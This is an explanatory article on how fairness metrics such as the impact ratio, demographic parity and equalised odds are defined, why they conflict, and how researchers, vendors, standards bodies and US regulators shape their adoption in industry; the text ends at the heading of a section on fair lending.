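# How standards, regulators and project partners drive the adoption of fairness metrics in industry AI

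## What fairness metrics are and who asks for them

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. It is calculated from a table of decisions that lists each person's group and, for some metrics, the outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid or a new hire could do the job. The result is a ratio or a difference. The groups are usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Researchers have proposed more than twenty such formulas and have not agreed on which one shows that a system is fair, according to *Fairness in machine learning*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings.

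Most of these formulas began in research papers, and many now appear in commercial software and compliance files. In outline, a researcher defines a metric, a project partner asks for it, a vendor builds it into a product, and a firm that uses the product shows the result to a regulator. A project partner is an outside organisation, such as a bank or insurer, that supplies the research group with data, money or a use case. Equalised odds, one of the metrics defined below, has followed at least part of this sequence. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed it together with a way of adjusting a finished model to satisfy it, and Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, now includes a function that makes the adjustment. By contrast, US regulators wrote the impact ratio into employment guidelines in 1978, almost four decades before computer scientists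 turned it into a general-purpose metric.

### The common metrics, on one example

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants to interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 6 |
| Total selected | 52 | 38 |

In the formulas, $\hat{Y}=1$ stands for a selected applicant, $Y=1$ for a qualified one, and $G$ for the applicant's group. The bar in $\Pr(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ means "among".

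The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the system selects, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$. It is 0.52 for group A and 0.38 for group B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)}{\max_h \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=h)}$$

For group B that is 0.38/0.52, or 0.73. (Lenders call the same quantity the adverse impact ratio.)

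Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

Developers usually report the distance from parity, here 0.14. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and describes that threshold as a research convention with no legal standing.

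Nothing so far depends on who was qualified. Equal opportunity does. It requires the system to select the same share of qualified people from each group, which statisticians call the true positive rate:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

The software selected 48 of 60 qualified applicants in group A and 32 of 40 in group B. Both come to 0.80, so it passes. Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds a matching one for unqualified people, whose selection rate is the false positive rate:

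$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Here 4 of 40 and 6 of 60 both come to 0.10, and the software passes again.

Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the people selected. Among them, the share who really are qualified (the precision, or positive predictive value) should be the same in each group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b)$$

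That share is 48/52, or 0.92, for group A and 32/38, or 0.84, for group B. Interviewing a selected applicant from group B is therefore somewhat more likely to waste the interviewer's time, so the software fails this metric.

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity on two grounds. A firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match. The metric can also rule out a perfect system. Software that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would take 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. That is lower than the 0.73 for the software in the table, which makes 30 mistakes in 200 decisions.

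That argument depends on who was labelled "qualified", though, and people assigned those labels. If past managers underrated women, a system can have equal error rates measured against their ratings and still repeat their bias. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with both neutral scores and scores with a gender bias added, to compare what a model learns from each. A real employer has only one set of scores and no indication of whether it is biased, so it is reasonable to look at selection rates as well, at least in hiring. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) considered demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for criminal risk.

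### Why the metrics conflict

The metrics disagree in the example because the two groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, which is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a system with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the base rate $p$, the precision PPV, the false positive rate FPR, and the share of qualified people the system misses FNR. As a fraction of the whole group, the qualified people selected come to $p(1-\text{FNR})$ and the unqualified people selected to $(1-p)\text{FPR}$. Precision fixes the ratio of the unqualified to the qualified among those selected at $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Rearranging gives

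$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups share the same PPV and the same FNR but differ in $p$, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. In the example, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B. To match group A's precision while still finding 80% of the qualified people in group B, the software would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 0.10 to about 0.04, which would violate equalised odds. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) contains a similar result for calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same probability in every group.

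To meet a common US rule of thumb, the employer needs an impact ratio of 0.8, which means selecting 42 people from group B instead of 38. If the extra four are qualified, group B's true positive rate rises to 0.90, compared with 0.80 for group A. If they are unqualified, group B's false positive rate rises to 0.17, compared with 0.10 for group A. The employer can satisfy both the rule of thumb and equalised odds by choosing less carefully. If it selects 10 unqualified people from group A and 15 from group B, both groups have a false positive rate of 0.25 and the impact ratio rises to 0.81. This gives interviews to 15 more unqualified people than before, with no obvious benefit to anyone else.

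The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both claims correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have different error rates for the two groups.

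More data or better engineering can narrow these gaps. The theorem concerns exact equality, so a firm that allows some tolerance may pass several metrics at once, but somebody still has to choose the metric and the tolerance. The Brookings paper advises designers to choose before release and to involve users. The timing matters because a firm that picks its metric after seeing the results can often find one it passes.

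### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Long before machine learning, US law recognised two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact entered employment law through the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Court held that the company could be liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

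Congress wrote a version of the test into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on law, sets out how a claim proceeds in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In lending, the search for such an alternative has become a search for a less discriminatory algorithm. A fairness metric can measure the disparity and help show whether an alternative would reduce it, but it cannot establish that the practice was unjustified.

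The number 0.8 comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Four federal agencies issued the guidelines jointly, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for the disparity itself. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool atypical.

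With an impact ratio of 0.73, the employer in the example fails the rule, but whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the test. If the software favoured neither group, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.047 under a standard chi-squared test and about 0.065 under Fisher's exact test, which courts also accept. Only the chi-squared result is significant at the usual 5% threshold. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 0.52 and 0.45, the employer would pass the rule with an impact ratio of 0.87, even though the gap would be far larger than chance could plausibly explain.

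Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists lost all this when they borrowed the rule. (McKenna and Chen worked at Parity, a company selling services in this field.) They write that courts give more weight to significance tests, and that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Yet a formula published in 2015 defined disparate impact in a dataset as a ratio of 0.8 or less, and popular software toolkits copied it. The formula also divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the guidelines divide by the rate of the most selected group, which may be a different one. Another weakness is that the result depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. If a system accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, but the second group is rejected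 at twice the rate of the first.

Trying to avoid disparate impact can also lead to disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Developers who tune a model to improve a fairness metric run a similar risk. For instance, the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed can apply a different cut-off score to each group, so it uses the protected characteristic when making decisions.

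The Office of Legal Counsel went much further in June 2026. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because liability for effects alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. On its reading, disparate impact is a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) disagrees, arguing that an AI screener can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot explain, so the legal test should remain whether the tool measures what the job requires. Metrics that compare groups are central to a law about effects but would be at most a clue under a law about intent.

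### The parties

Researchers define the metrics, prove theorems about them and test methods for improving them. Most work in universities, some work for companies and a few work alone. They already refer to regulation when explaining their work. For example, Peña and colleagues, a university group in Madrid, cite the European Union's AI Act as part of the background to their hiring study. A metric suits researchers because it gives them a number they can compare with other people's results on the same public data.

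A project partner can offer real decisions and a real use for the result, which those public datasets lack. A bank, for example, can supply years of loan records, including who repaid. It also has to satisfy lawyers, customers and perhaps an examiner, and may want the project to report a particular number.

Vendors sell AI systems, the software for checking them, or both. Their choices shape what everyone else measures, since most users compute the metrics their software offers. The toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 calculate metrics at one point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, as Narla describes it, recalculates bias metrics on successive windows of live data and sends an alert when one leaves an allowed range, which someone has to set.

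Standards bodies write technical documents that firms can adopt. The main international ones in this area are ISO, the IEC and the IEEE. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST cannot enforce what it publishes. When it wrote its earlier cybersecurity framework, it asked for written input, held workshops around the country and took comments on a draft, so the firms that would later use the framework helped write it.

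Regulators apply the law to firms, some mainly by acting on complaints and others through supervision, which means routinely inspecting firms whether or not anyone has complained. Supervision is normal in banking. Regulators can also make firms measure fairness by asking for records. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep data on selection by race and sex, and the agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer lacks the data and has few workers from some group. AI screening tools may still go unchecked, because they are often just one component of a hiring process, and the agencies do not usually expect employers to check each component if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact.

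### Law, guidance, standard and contract

The weight of a request for a metric depends heavily on where it is written down. A statute binds everyone it covers, and courts enforce it. A legislature can repeal it and a court can narrow it or strike it down, but an agency cannot simply withdraw it. Some laws name a metric, though Title VII does not. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which someone other than the developer or user checks for group disparities and reports selection rates and impact ratios (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*).

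Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it reads the law. Firms follow it because it describes what the regulator will look for, and sometimes because following it gives them a defence. A regulator can withdraw that defence quickly. In June 2026 the EEOC voted, without first taking public comment, to rescind separate 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warned members that they could no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines to defend anything they did afterwards.

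The EEOC is also moving to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. It sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review points out that other agencies could keep applying their own copies, but some have already pulled back. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, and the Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Private lawsuits would still be possible. Constangy, a law firm that advises employers, tells them in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) to keep monitoring, because liability under the statute will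 outlast the guidelines. The agencies wrote in the Federal Register (1978) that a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it, but they were summarizing existing case law and cited *Griggs* for the principle.

A voluntary standard has no legal force by itself. Firms adopt one to signal quality to customers, and committees can usually revise it faster than a government can revise a regulation. But US regulators often incorporate a standard into a binding rule by reference, and in the European Union a firm that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request) is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

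A contract clause binds only the parties who sign it, but they can make it as exact as they like. A bank could require a vendor to report impact ratios every quarter and keep them above 0.8, even though US credit law, as Narla notes, does not adopt the four-fifths rule. The bank can enforce the clause by withholding payment or suing, but an applicant the software rejects usually cannot enforce it. The clause also stays in force after a change of government, unless the parties renegotiate it.

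People who study the spread of fairness metrics disagree about what drives it and whether it does any good. Supporters argue that a number makes fairness practical, because engineers can test for it and regulators can check it. Others attribute the spread to supervision and doubt that many firms would measure disparities without inspections. A more sceptical group sees symbolic compliance, in which firms adopt procedures that look like obedience to the law but do not change the conduct the law targets. Some critics worry more about fairness research, which they believe is narrowing to questions that a metric can answer.

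## The case that metrics make fairness workable for researchers, firms and regulators

The researcher who helped build a bank's lending model wants a publishable result, the bank wants to avoid lawsuits, and an examiner wants evidence for a file. They can all use an impact ratio of 0.73 without agreeing on what fairness means. The bank can store the figure, compare it with last quarter's and send it to the examiner, who can recompute it from the same table of decisions. A written promise to treat applicants fairly is much harder to use this way, because two honest readers can disagree about whether the bank kept it.

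The strongest argument for fairness metrics is that they give engineering teams tasks that a manager can assign, budget for and check. "Bring the impact ratio above 0.8 without losing accuracy" is such a task, but "be fair" is not. The argument does not require a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness. On this view, a crude number that a team computes every month will probably help applicants more than a better idea that nobody knows how to apply. Most of the research examines an earlier step in the argument, whether metrics help people with different aims work together.

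### Doable problems and packages

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories in the 1980s. In 1987 she argued that a scientific problem becomes "doable" when the work fits together at three levels: the experiment, which is a set of tasks; the laboratory, where people carry out those tasks, with its staff, equipment and budget; and the social world, which is everyone outside with a stake in the problem, such as funders, journals and other disciplines. Scientists spend a lot of time keeping the three in line by planning, hiring, scheduling and persuading, which Fujimura called articulation work. This work is easier when resources are plentiful and everyone knows who does what, and harder when the future is uncertain.

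*Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to fairness research. Its example is a doctoral student who wants to run a user study of a tool that explains a model's decisions. The student needs recording equipment, training in user studies, participants, a supervisor with time to spare and a research community that accepts user studies as a proper method. If any of these is missing, the student has to find a way around the gap. If the work has no outside support at all, the problem is not doable, however interesting it is.

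One way to cut articulation work is to offer other people a package. Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), defined this as a clear set of conventions that reduces the need for discretion and trial and error. Her example combined a theory, that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it. Tailoring an approach to the interests of every laboratory and funder would have been very expensive. Once the techniques were standardised, laboratories could adopt theory and method together. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health listed 54 projects on cancer genes, worth $5.5 million; by 1987 it was funding 648, worth $103.2 million. (The agency created the category only in 1983, so some of the growth may be relabelling.)

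Fairness metrics fit this description reasonably well. Researchers can reuse a published formula and a public dataset, and a bank can run the same code on its own records. But Fujimura's account does not depend on the cancer theory being correct. She wrote that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had. The spread of fairness metrics is therefore good evidence that they are convenient, but it does little to show that they measure the right thing.

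### Ten researchers and their outside supporters

Fahimi and colleagues looked for the same process in fairness research. In 2022 they interviewed ten senior computer scientists in six European countries, for an hour to an hour and a half each. Of the twenty people they had listed from the directory of an EU-funded project on fair AI, eleven agreed to an interview and ten took part. All ten had doctorates in computer science and had led at least one research project. In their accounts, three outside parties determined what they could work on: the computer science community, project partners and regulatory bodies.

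Computer scientists were slow to accept fairness as a research topic. Participants recalled that before about 2015, the field cared mostly about speed and scale and did not see fairness as a serious problem. One remembered searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. Early contributors won their colleagues over with work that looked like computer science: they trained an ordinary classifier on a biased dataset and showed which subgroups it disadvantaged. By the time of the study, one participant's early paper had more than 4,000 citations.

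Participants most often mentioned banks, credit agencies and insurers as project partners, along with hospitals, police forces and broadcasters. A partner's budget could limit the research. A professor in Italy described working with a bank on fair credit scoring. In principle, the team could have built several models that predicted default over different periods, such as six months or a year, so that each user could choose the period that suited them, but the bank could not afford to build and maintain them all.

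A professor in the Netherlands was working with an insurer on risk models that included fairness techniques. He said the company did not necessarily consider its existing practice unfair, but wanted to be prepared in case legislation came, and even to "steer the discussion" about it. The Italian professor also attributed his partner's interest to the law. He compared it with privacy twenty years earlier, when in his view nobody cared until regulations arrived.

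The insurer's case partly supports the workability argument. The metrics gave the company a concrete way to prepare for a law that did not yet exist, which a general principle probably would not have done. But a firm that has built its systems around one metric also has a reason to want the law to adopt that metric.

The participants dealt with regulators mainly through their partners, though EU institutions also funded some of their work. Most expected regulation to help. One wanted "some common ground where you can stand on, and these are standards". The Italian professor suggested that bodies like ISO should control and audit AI development. He also wanted people harmed by the systems to have a way to report their cases and to receive compensation. Fahimi and colleagues interpret the wish for standards partly as a wish for guidance on making fairness doable. Without agreed metrics and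 benchmarks, researchers had to work out a separate solution with each partner.

Fahimi and colleagues state the case for metrics most directly in a passage on laboratory work. They write that because metrics exist, project partners can ask researchers to implement them in the partners' own systems, and that metrics offer a "potential" way of telling regulators that a firm adheres to a standard. This is plausible, and a defender of metrics would describe the same sequence of request, implementation and report. But the paper supports it with no interview quotation, and the word "potential" suggests that the researchers had not seen a firm use a metric this way.

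The interviews reveal more about the work that researchers did not do. Projects usually lasted three to five years, and leaders had to find posts for existing staff, write proposals and keep publishing. Several had hoped to run user studies but ran short of time. A researcher in Greece could not think of a project that had involved a real end user with the research software. A researcher in Germany who wanted to know how users perceived a system asked his own colleagues to stand in for them. The Dutch professor sent doctoral students to partners' offices for "short ethnographic studies", which involved no formal training and lasted several days, far less time than an ethnographer would normally spend. Fahimi and colleagues, following Fujimura, call such improvisation tinkering. Metrics needed much less of it because the people, skills and software were already in the laboratory.

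Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that their ten interviewees, most of them from one project, cannot represent the field. They also warn that people in interviews tend to describe their reasons as neater than they were. A more serious weakness for the question of who drives adoption is that the accounts of the bank and the insurer come only from professors. Nobody from either company explained what it had asked for or why, and an academic partner may not know what the company's lawyers had said.

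### Whether a metric is a boundary object

The insurer and the professor were able to collaborate even if they wanted different things. A well-known explanation is that people can cooperate without consensus, as Star and Griesemer (1989) concluded in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, needed thousands of specimens to study how climate and terrain limit where species live. He depended on amateur naturalists, trappers, farmers and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander, but few of them shared his theoretical interests. Many of the amateurs wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and some of the others took part for money.

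Part of their explanation is the boundary object, a thing that each group can adapt to its own needs but that keeps enough of a common identity for all of them to recognise it. It is loosely defined when the groups use it together and more tightly defined when one group uses it alone. They found four types in the museum:

- A repository is an indexed collection, such as the museum itself, from which each group takes what it needs.
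- An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit many cases, such as a species.
- Coincident boundaries are a shared outline with different contents. Collectors filled in the map of California with trails and campsites, and biologists filled in the same outline with ecological zones.
- A standardised form collects the same information everywhere, like the sheet that a collector completed for each animal.

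A fairness metric most resembles the standardised form. To calculate an impact ratio, someone has to record how many people in each group applied and how many of them the firm selected. A clerk can do this without a theory of justice, much as a trapper could write down where he caught a gopher without knowing evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer thought Grinnell's methods spread so well because they specified how to do the work but not why.

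But a standardised form is not automatically a boundary object in the full sense. Star's later article, *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), sets out three components of the idea. The object has interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can read it differently; its structure suits the information and work needs of the groups that use it; and people move continually back and forth between the loose shared version and the tailored local ones. Star complained that most writers had looked only at the first.

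The impact ratio easily meets the first condition. An engineer sees a quantity to optimise, a lawyer sees evidence and a compliance officer sees a line in a report. It meets the second for those three, though a rejected applicant learns almost nothing from it about her own case. The third is doubtful. Firms certainly tailor the ratio by deciding which groups to compare, which stage of hiring counts as selection and how many months to include, but they may not tell anyone. Many users of the popular toolkits probably never noticed, for instance, that the denominator had changed from the one in the US guidelines, whereas Grinnell taught his collectors the method and enforced it.

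A metric can arguably become a boundary object when its users keep discussing what it stands for. Once a contract has fixed the groups, the formula and the threshold, the number may still be very useful, but the parties have little left to interpret.

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) tried to set up such a discussion at Kiva, a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Its recommender system affects which borrowers get funded. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the researchers ran three workshops with nine employees from five departments, who tended to see fairness from the point of view of the borrowers, lenders or local lending partners they worked with. Participants in each workshop still agreed on three indicators. The most popular were the share of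 lenders who come back and the funding rates of loans that were close to expiring or nearly funded.

The employees found it much harder to say whether the platform was fair overall, or how improving one indicator would affect the others. One asked whether comparing how fast loans get funded was "even" a measure of fairness. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, one of whom works at Kiva, do not see this as a failure, because they want the indicators to start conversations. If borrowers' photographs affect funding, for instance, staff who know the borrowers can explain how hard it is for some to take a good picture, and staff who know the lenders can explain what lenders respond to. The team has not yet built the dashboard, so nobody has observed the indicators in daily use. No lenders or borrowers helped choose the indicators.

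### From formulas to products

Software developers have also packaged the metrics in free toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which a programmer can add to an existing project. AI Fairness 360 includes the disparate impact ratio and the gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates, according to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025). It also includes methods for reducing the gaps, many of which overlap with Fairlearn's, according to *OxonFair* (2024), a paper introducing a rival toolkit. Some of these methods change the training data, for example by giving certain records more weight. Others change the training itself. In adversarial debiasing, developers train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and train the first to make that difficult. A third kind adjusts the model's output without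 changing the model.

Users of the toolkits decide when to measure fairness, whereas cloud monitoring products such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify keep measuring it after a model goes live. Clarify's metrics include conditional demographic disparity, which legal scholars proposed with European law in mind. Such monitoring may be the most practical option for a large firm, because the operations team can track fairness alongside everything else it monitors.

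Startups sell similar products and have been studied more closely. Hertweck and Guido (2024), in *20% Increase in fairness for Black applicants*, found 21 startups that claimed to offer fairness metrics. Their preliminary results cover six, which they analysed using websites, documentation and videos because they had no access to the products. They could identify the metrics for four: Arize, Etiq AI, FairPlay and Fiddler AI. The table lists these metrics and applies each to the hypothetical employer's interview software.

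| Metric | Startups that offer it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | All four | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | Arize, Etiq AI, Fiddler AI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate parity | Arize | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equalised odds (both of the rates above) | Etiq AI | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.10 |
| Group benefit parity (number selected divided by number qualified) | Fiddler AI | 0.87 | 0.95 |

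FairPlay apparently used a single metric in all its reports, so its customers would see a disparity in this software. A customer of Arize or Etiq AI could see either a disparity or a clean result, depending on which metric they read. All but one of the metrics that Hertweck and Guido identified compare groups. The exception is individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. Etiq AI mentioned it but did not explain how to tell who is similar. Hertweck and Guido suspect that vendors prefer group metrics because these are easy to implement and need no knowledge of the customer's business. If so, the same quality that makes a metric easy to pass from one organisation to another also determines which metrics reach the market.

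Hertweck and Guido looked for advice on choosing between the metrics and found very little. Fiddler AI's documentation described two different metrics, and wrote of each that it should be the same for both groups if they "are treated equally". The interview software therefore treats the groups equally by one metric, because their true positive rates match, and unequally by the other, because their group benefits differ. Arize published a decision tree, but customers can use it only if they already know whether their problem calls for equal representation or equal errors, which is most of what they need help deciding.

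The documentation also warned that nobody can optimise all the metrics at once. Hertweck and Guido call this incorrect, because the published impossibility theorems do not cover group benefit. A little algebra helps here. With $p$ again for the base rate, PPV for precision and TPR for the true positive rate,

$$\text{group benefit} = \frac{\text{number selected}}{\text{number qualified}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{PPV}} = \frac{\text{selection rate}}{p}$$

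The middle expression shows that group benefit and equal opportunity can both hold as long as precision is also equal, so Hertweck and Guido are right about that pair. The last expression shows that group benefit and demographic parity cannot both hold when $p$ differs between groups, unless the system selects nobody. Fiddler AI offered all three metrics, so its warning was sound, but a customer could not have learned from the warning which pairs conflict or why.

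Some of the marketing claimed much more than the mathematics supported. FairPlay promised banks on its website a "20% Increase in fairness for Black applicants", the phrase that gave the paper its title. A bank could perhaps raise an approval ratio by 20%, but calling that a 20% increase in fairness assumes that the ratio and fairness are the same thing.

### What people do with the toolkits

A metric makes fairness workable only if the people who run the software can use it. The first studies were discouraging. Lee and Singh (2021) compared six tools with what practitioners needed and found large gaps. Richardson and others (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners and called for tools that were easier to use and supported more kinds of model. Deng and others (2022) watched 11 practitioners use toolkits while thinking aloud. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*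 (2025) recounts that these participants asked for better teaching material. Some also tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. That seldom works, because other columns, such as gaps in employment, can carry much of the same information. If the firm deletes the column altogether, it also can no longer calculate the metrics.

A 2023 study by Balayn and others raises a more serious problem for the argument that metrics make fairness workable. Many of the practitioners in the study ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. A toolkit that shows a dozen metrics at once makes this easy. *OxonFair* cites work by Balayn and others when it warns that toolkits can produce a "flawed certification" of fairness.

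Those findings are several years old, and practice has since changed roughly as a defender of metrics would have predicted. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In studies from before 2022, most participants had little familiarity with the toolkits. Since 2023, researchers have found firms routinely using them to audit products and adapting them to their own processes, and some firms have set up dedicated pipelines for fairness testing. Practitioners praised the toolkits for sparing them from writing everything from scratch.

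The trend is probably real, though the review compares different groups of people at different times. Two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and people who volunteer to talk about responsible AI may work at unusually conscientious firms. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which developed Fairlearn, but they do report problems. Adoption seems to have grown faster than understanding. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that even the people in charge of responsible AI often lacked the expertise for it, and a 2025 study still found practitioners confusing disparate impact with equal opportunity.

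Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners to find out what leads individuals to use fairness toolkits. They recruited participants online and favoured people who already knew the tools. The strongest predictor of intending to use a toolkit was the belief that it would help with the job (standardised coefficient 0.47), and the strongest predictor of actual use was habit (0.54). The opinions of colleagues and managers had almost no effect (0.01), and support from the organisation had no significant effect.

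The first result fits the view that metrics spread because they are useful. The second is nearly circular, since people who use a tool regularly also use it often. Outside pressure may still matter, because the survey measured differences between individuals, and a bank's legal department may be the reason the whole team has the toolkit.

*From Literature to Practice* (2024) found that many tools for testing software fairness were hard to use and lacked detailed instructions, although some were cheap and ran in several programming environments. Deng and colleagues note that fairness toolkits also concentrate on a model's predictions and give little help with earlier decisions, such as who labels the data or what the model should predict.

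Generative AI poses a more basic difficulty because the standard metrics assume a table with one decision per person, and a chatbot's answers do not come in that form. An employer can still build such a table if it uses a chatbot to rank applicants, but there is no obvious way to build one if the chatbot drafts job advertisements or answers candidates' questions. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled to say what a fair output would be. No measure for these uses is yet as convenient as the impact ratio.

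### The objection to a common standard

Several of Fahimi and colleagues' participants wanted an official standard to settle which metrics to use. Fahimi and colleagues are wary of this. They suggest that fairness can mean different things to different people without being empty, so they compare it to a boundary object. If a standard fixed one meaning, computer scientists would have less reason to talk to social scientists, or to the people their systems affect, who might dispute that meaning. They would prefer companies, regulators, researchers and marginalised communities to work directly with each other. Samuel Moore quotes Star's more general observation that administrators and regulators often try to standardise a boundary object and stop the movement between its loose and its tailored versions.

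There is some evidence that a standard written by experts would leave out real disagreement. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked stakeholders without AI expertise to choose their own metrics and tolerances. Most participants applied different metrics to different characteristics, whereas AI experts commonly use one for all of them. Most participants also chose stricter limits, below 6%, while experts typically allow deviations of 10% or 20%, often for legal or operational reasons. These percentages are not fully comparable, because a 6% limit may be easier to meet on one metric than on another. Even so, many participants would probably have rejected systems that pass under ordinary industry practice.

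Fahimi and colleagues also report findings that partly weaken this objection. The lack of standards created extra work, and overworked researchers dropped user studies first. A standard that spared teams from negotiating the basics with every partner might give them more time to talk to the people the system affects. The interviews cannot show which effect would be larger, because no such standard existed in 2022.

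One possible compromise is to follow the approach Grinnell took at his museum. He standardised how collectors recorded an animal and left them free to care about it for their own reasons. A fairness standard could likewise specify how firms count applicants, define a selection and report the results for each group, while leaving the choice of metric and tolerance to the parties in each case. Anyone with the full table could then calculate the metric they thought right. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes one way for the parties to agree on a metric. An interactive system explains eight metrics to people without AI expertise, who state their own preferences and then negotiate a joint one. That takes time, and a bank with hundreds of models would be tempted to do it once and reuse the answer. The counting standard would not be neutral, because somebody would still have to decide which groups the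 table includes.

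## The case that regulators' inspections make firms measure: fair lending in the United States

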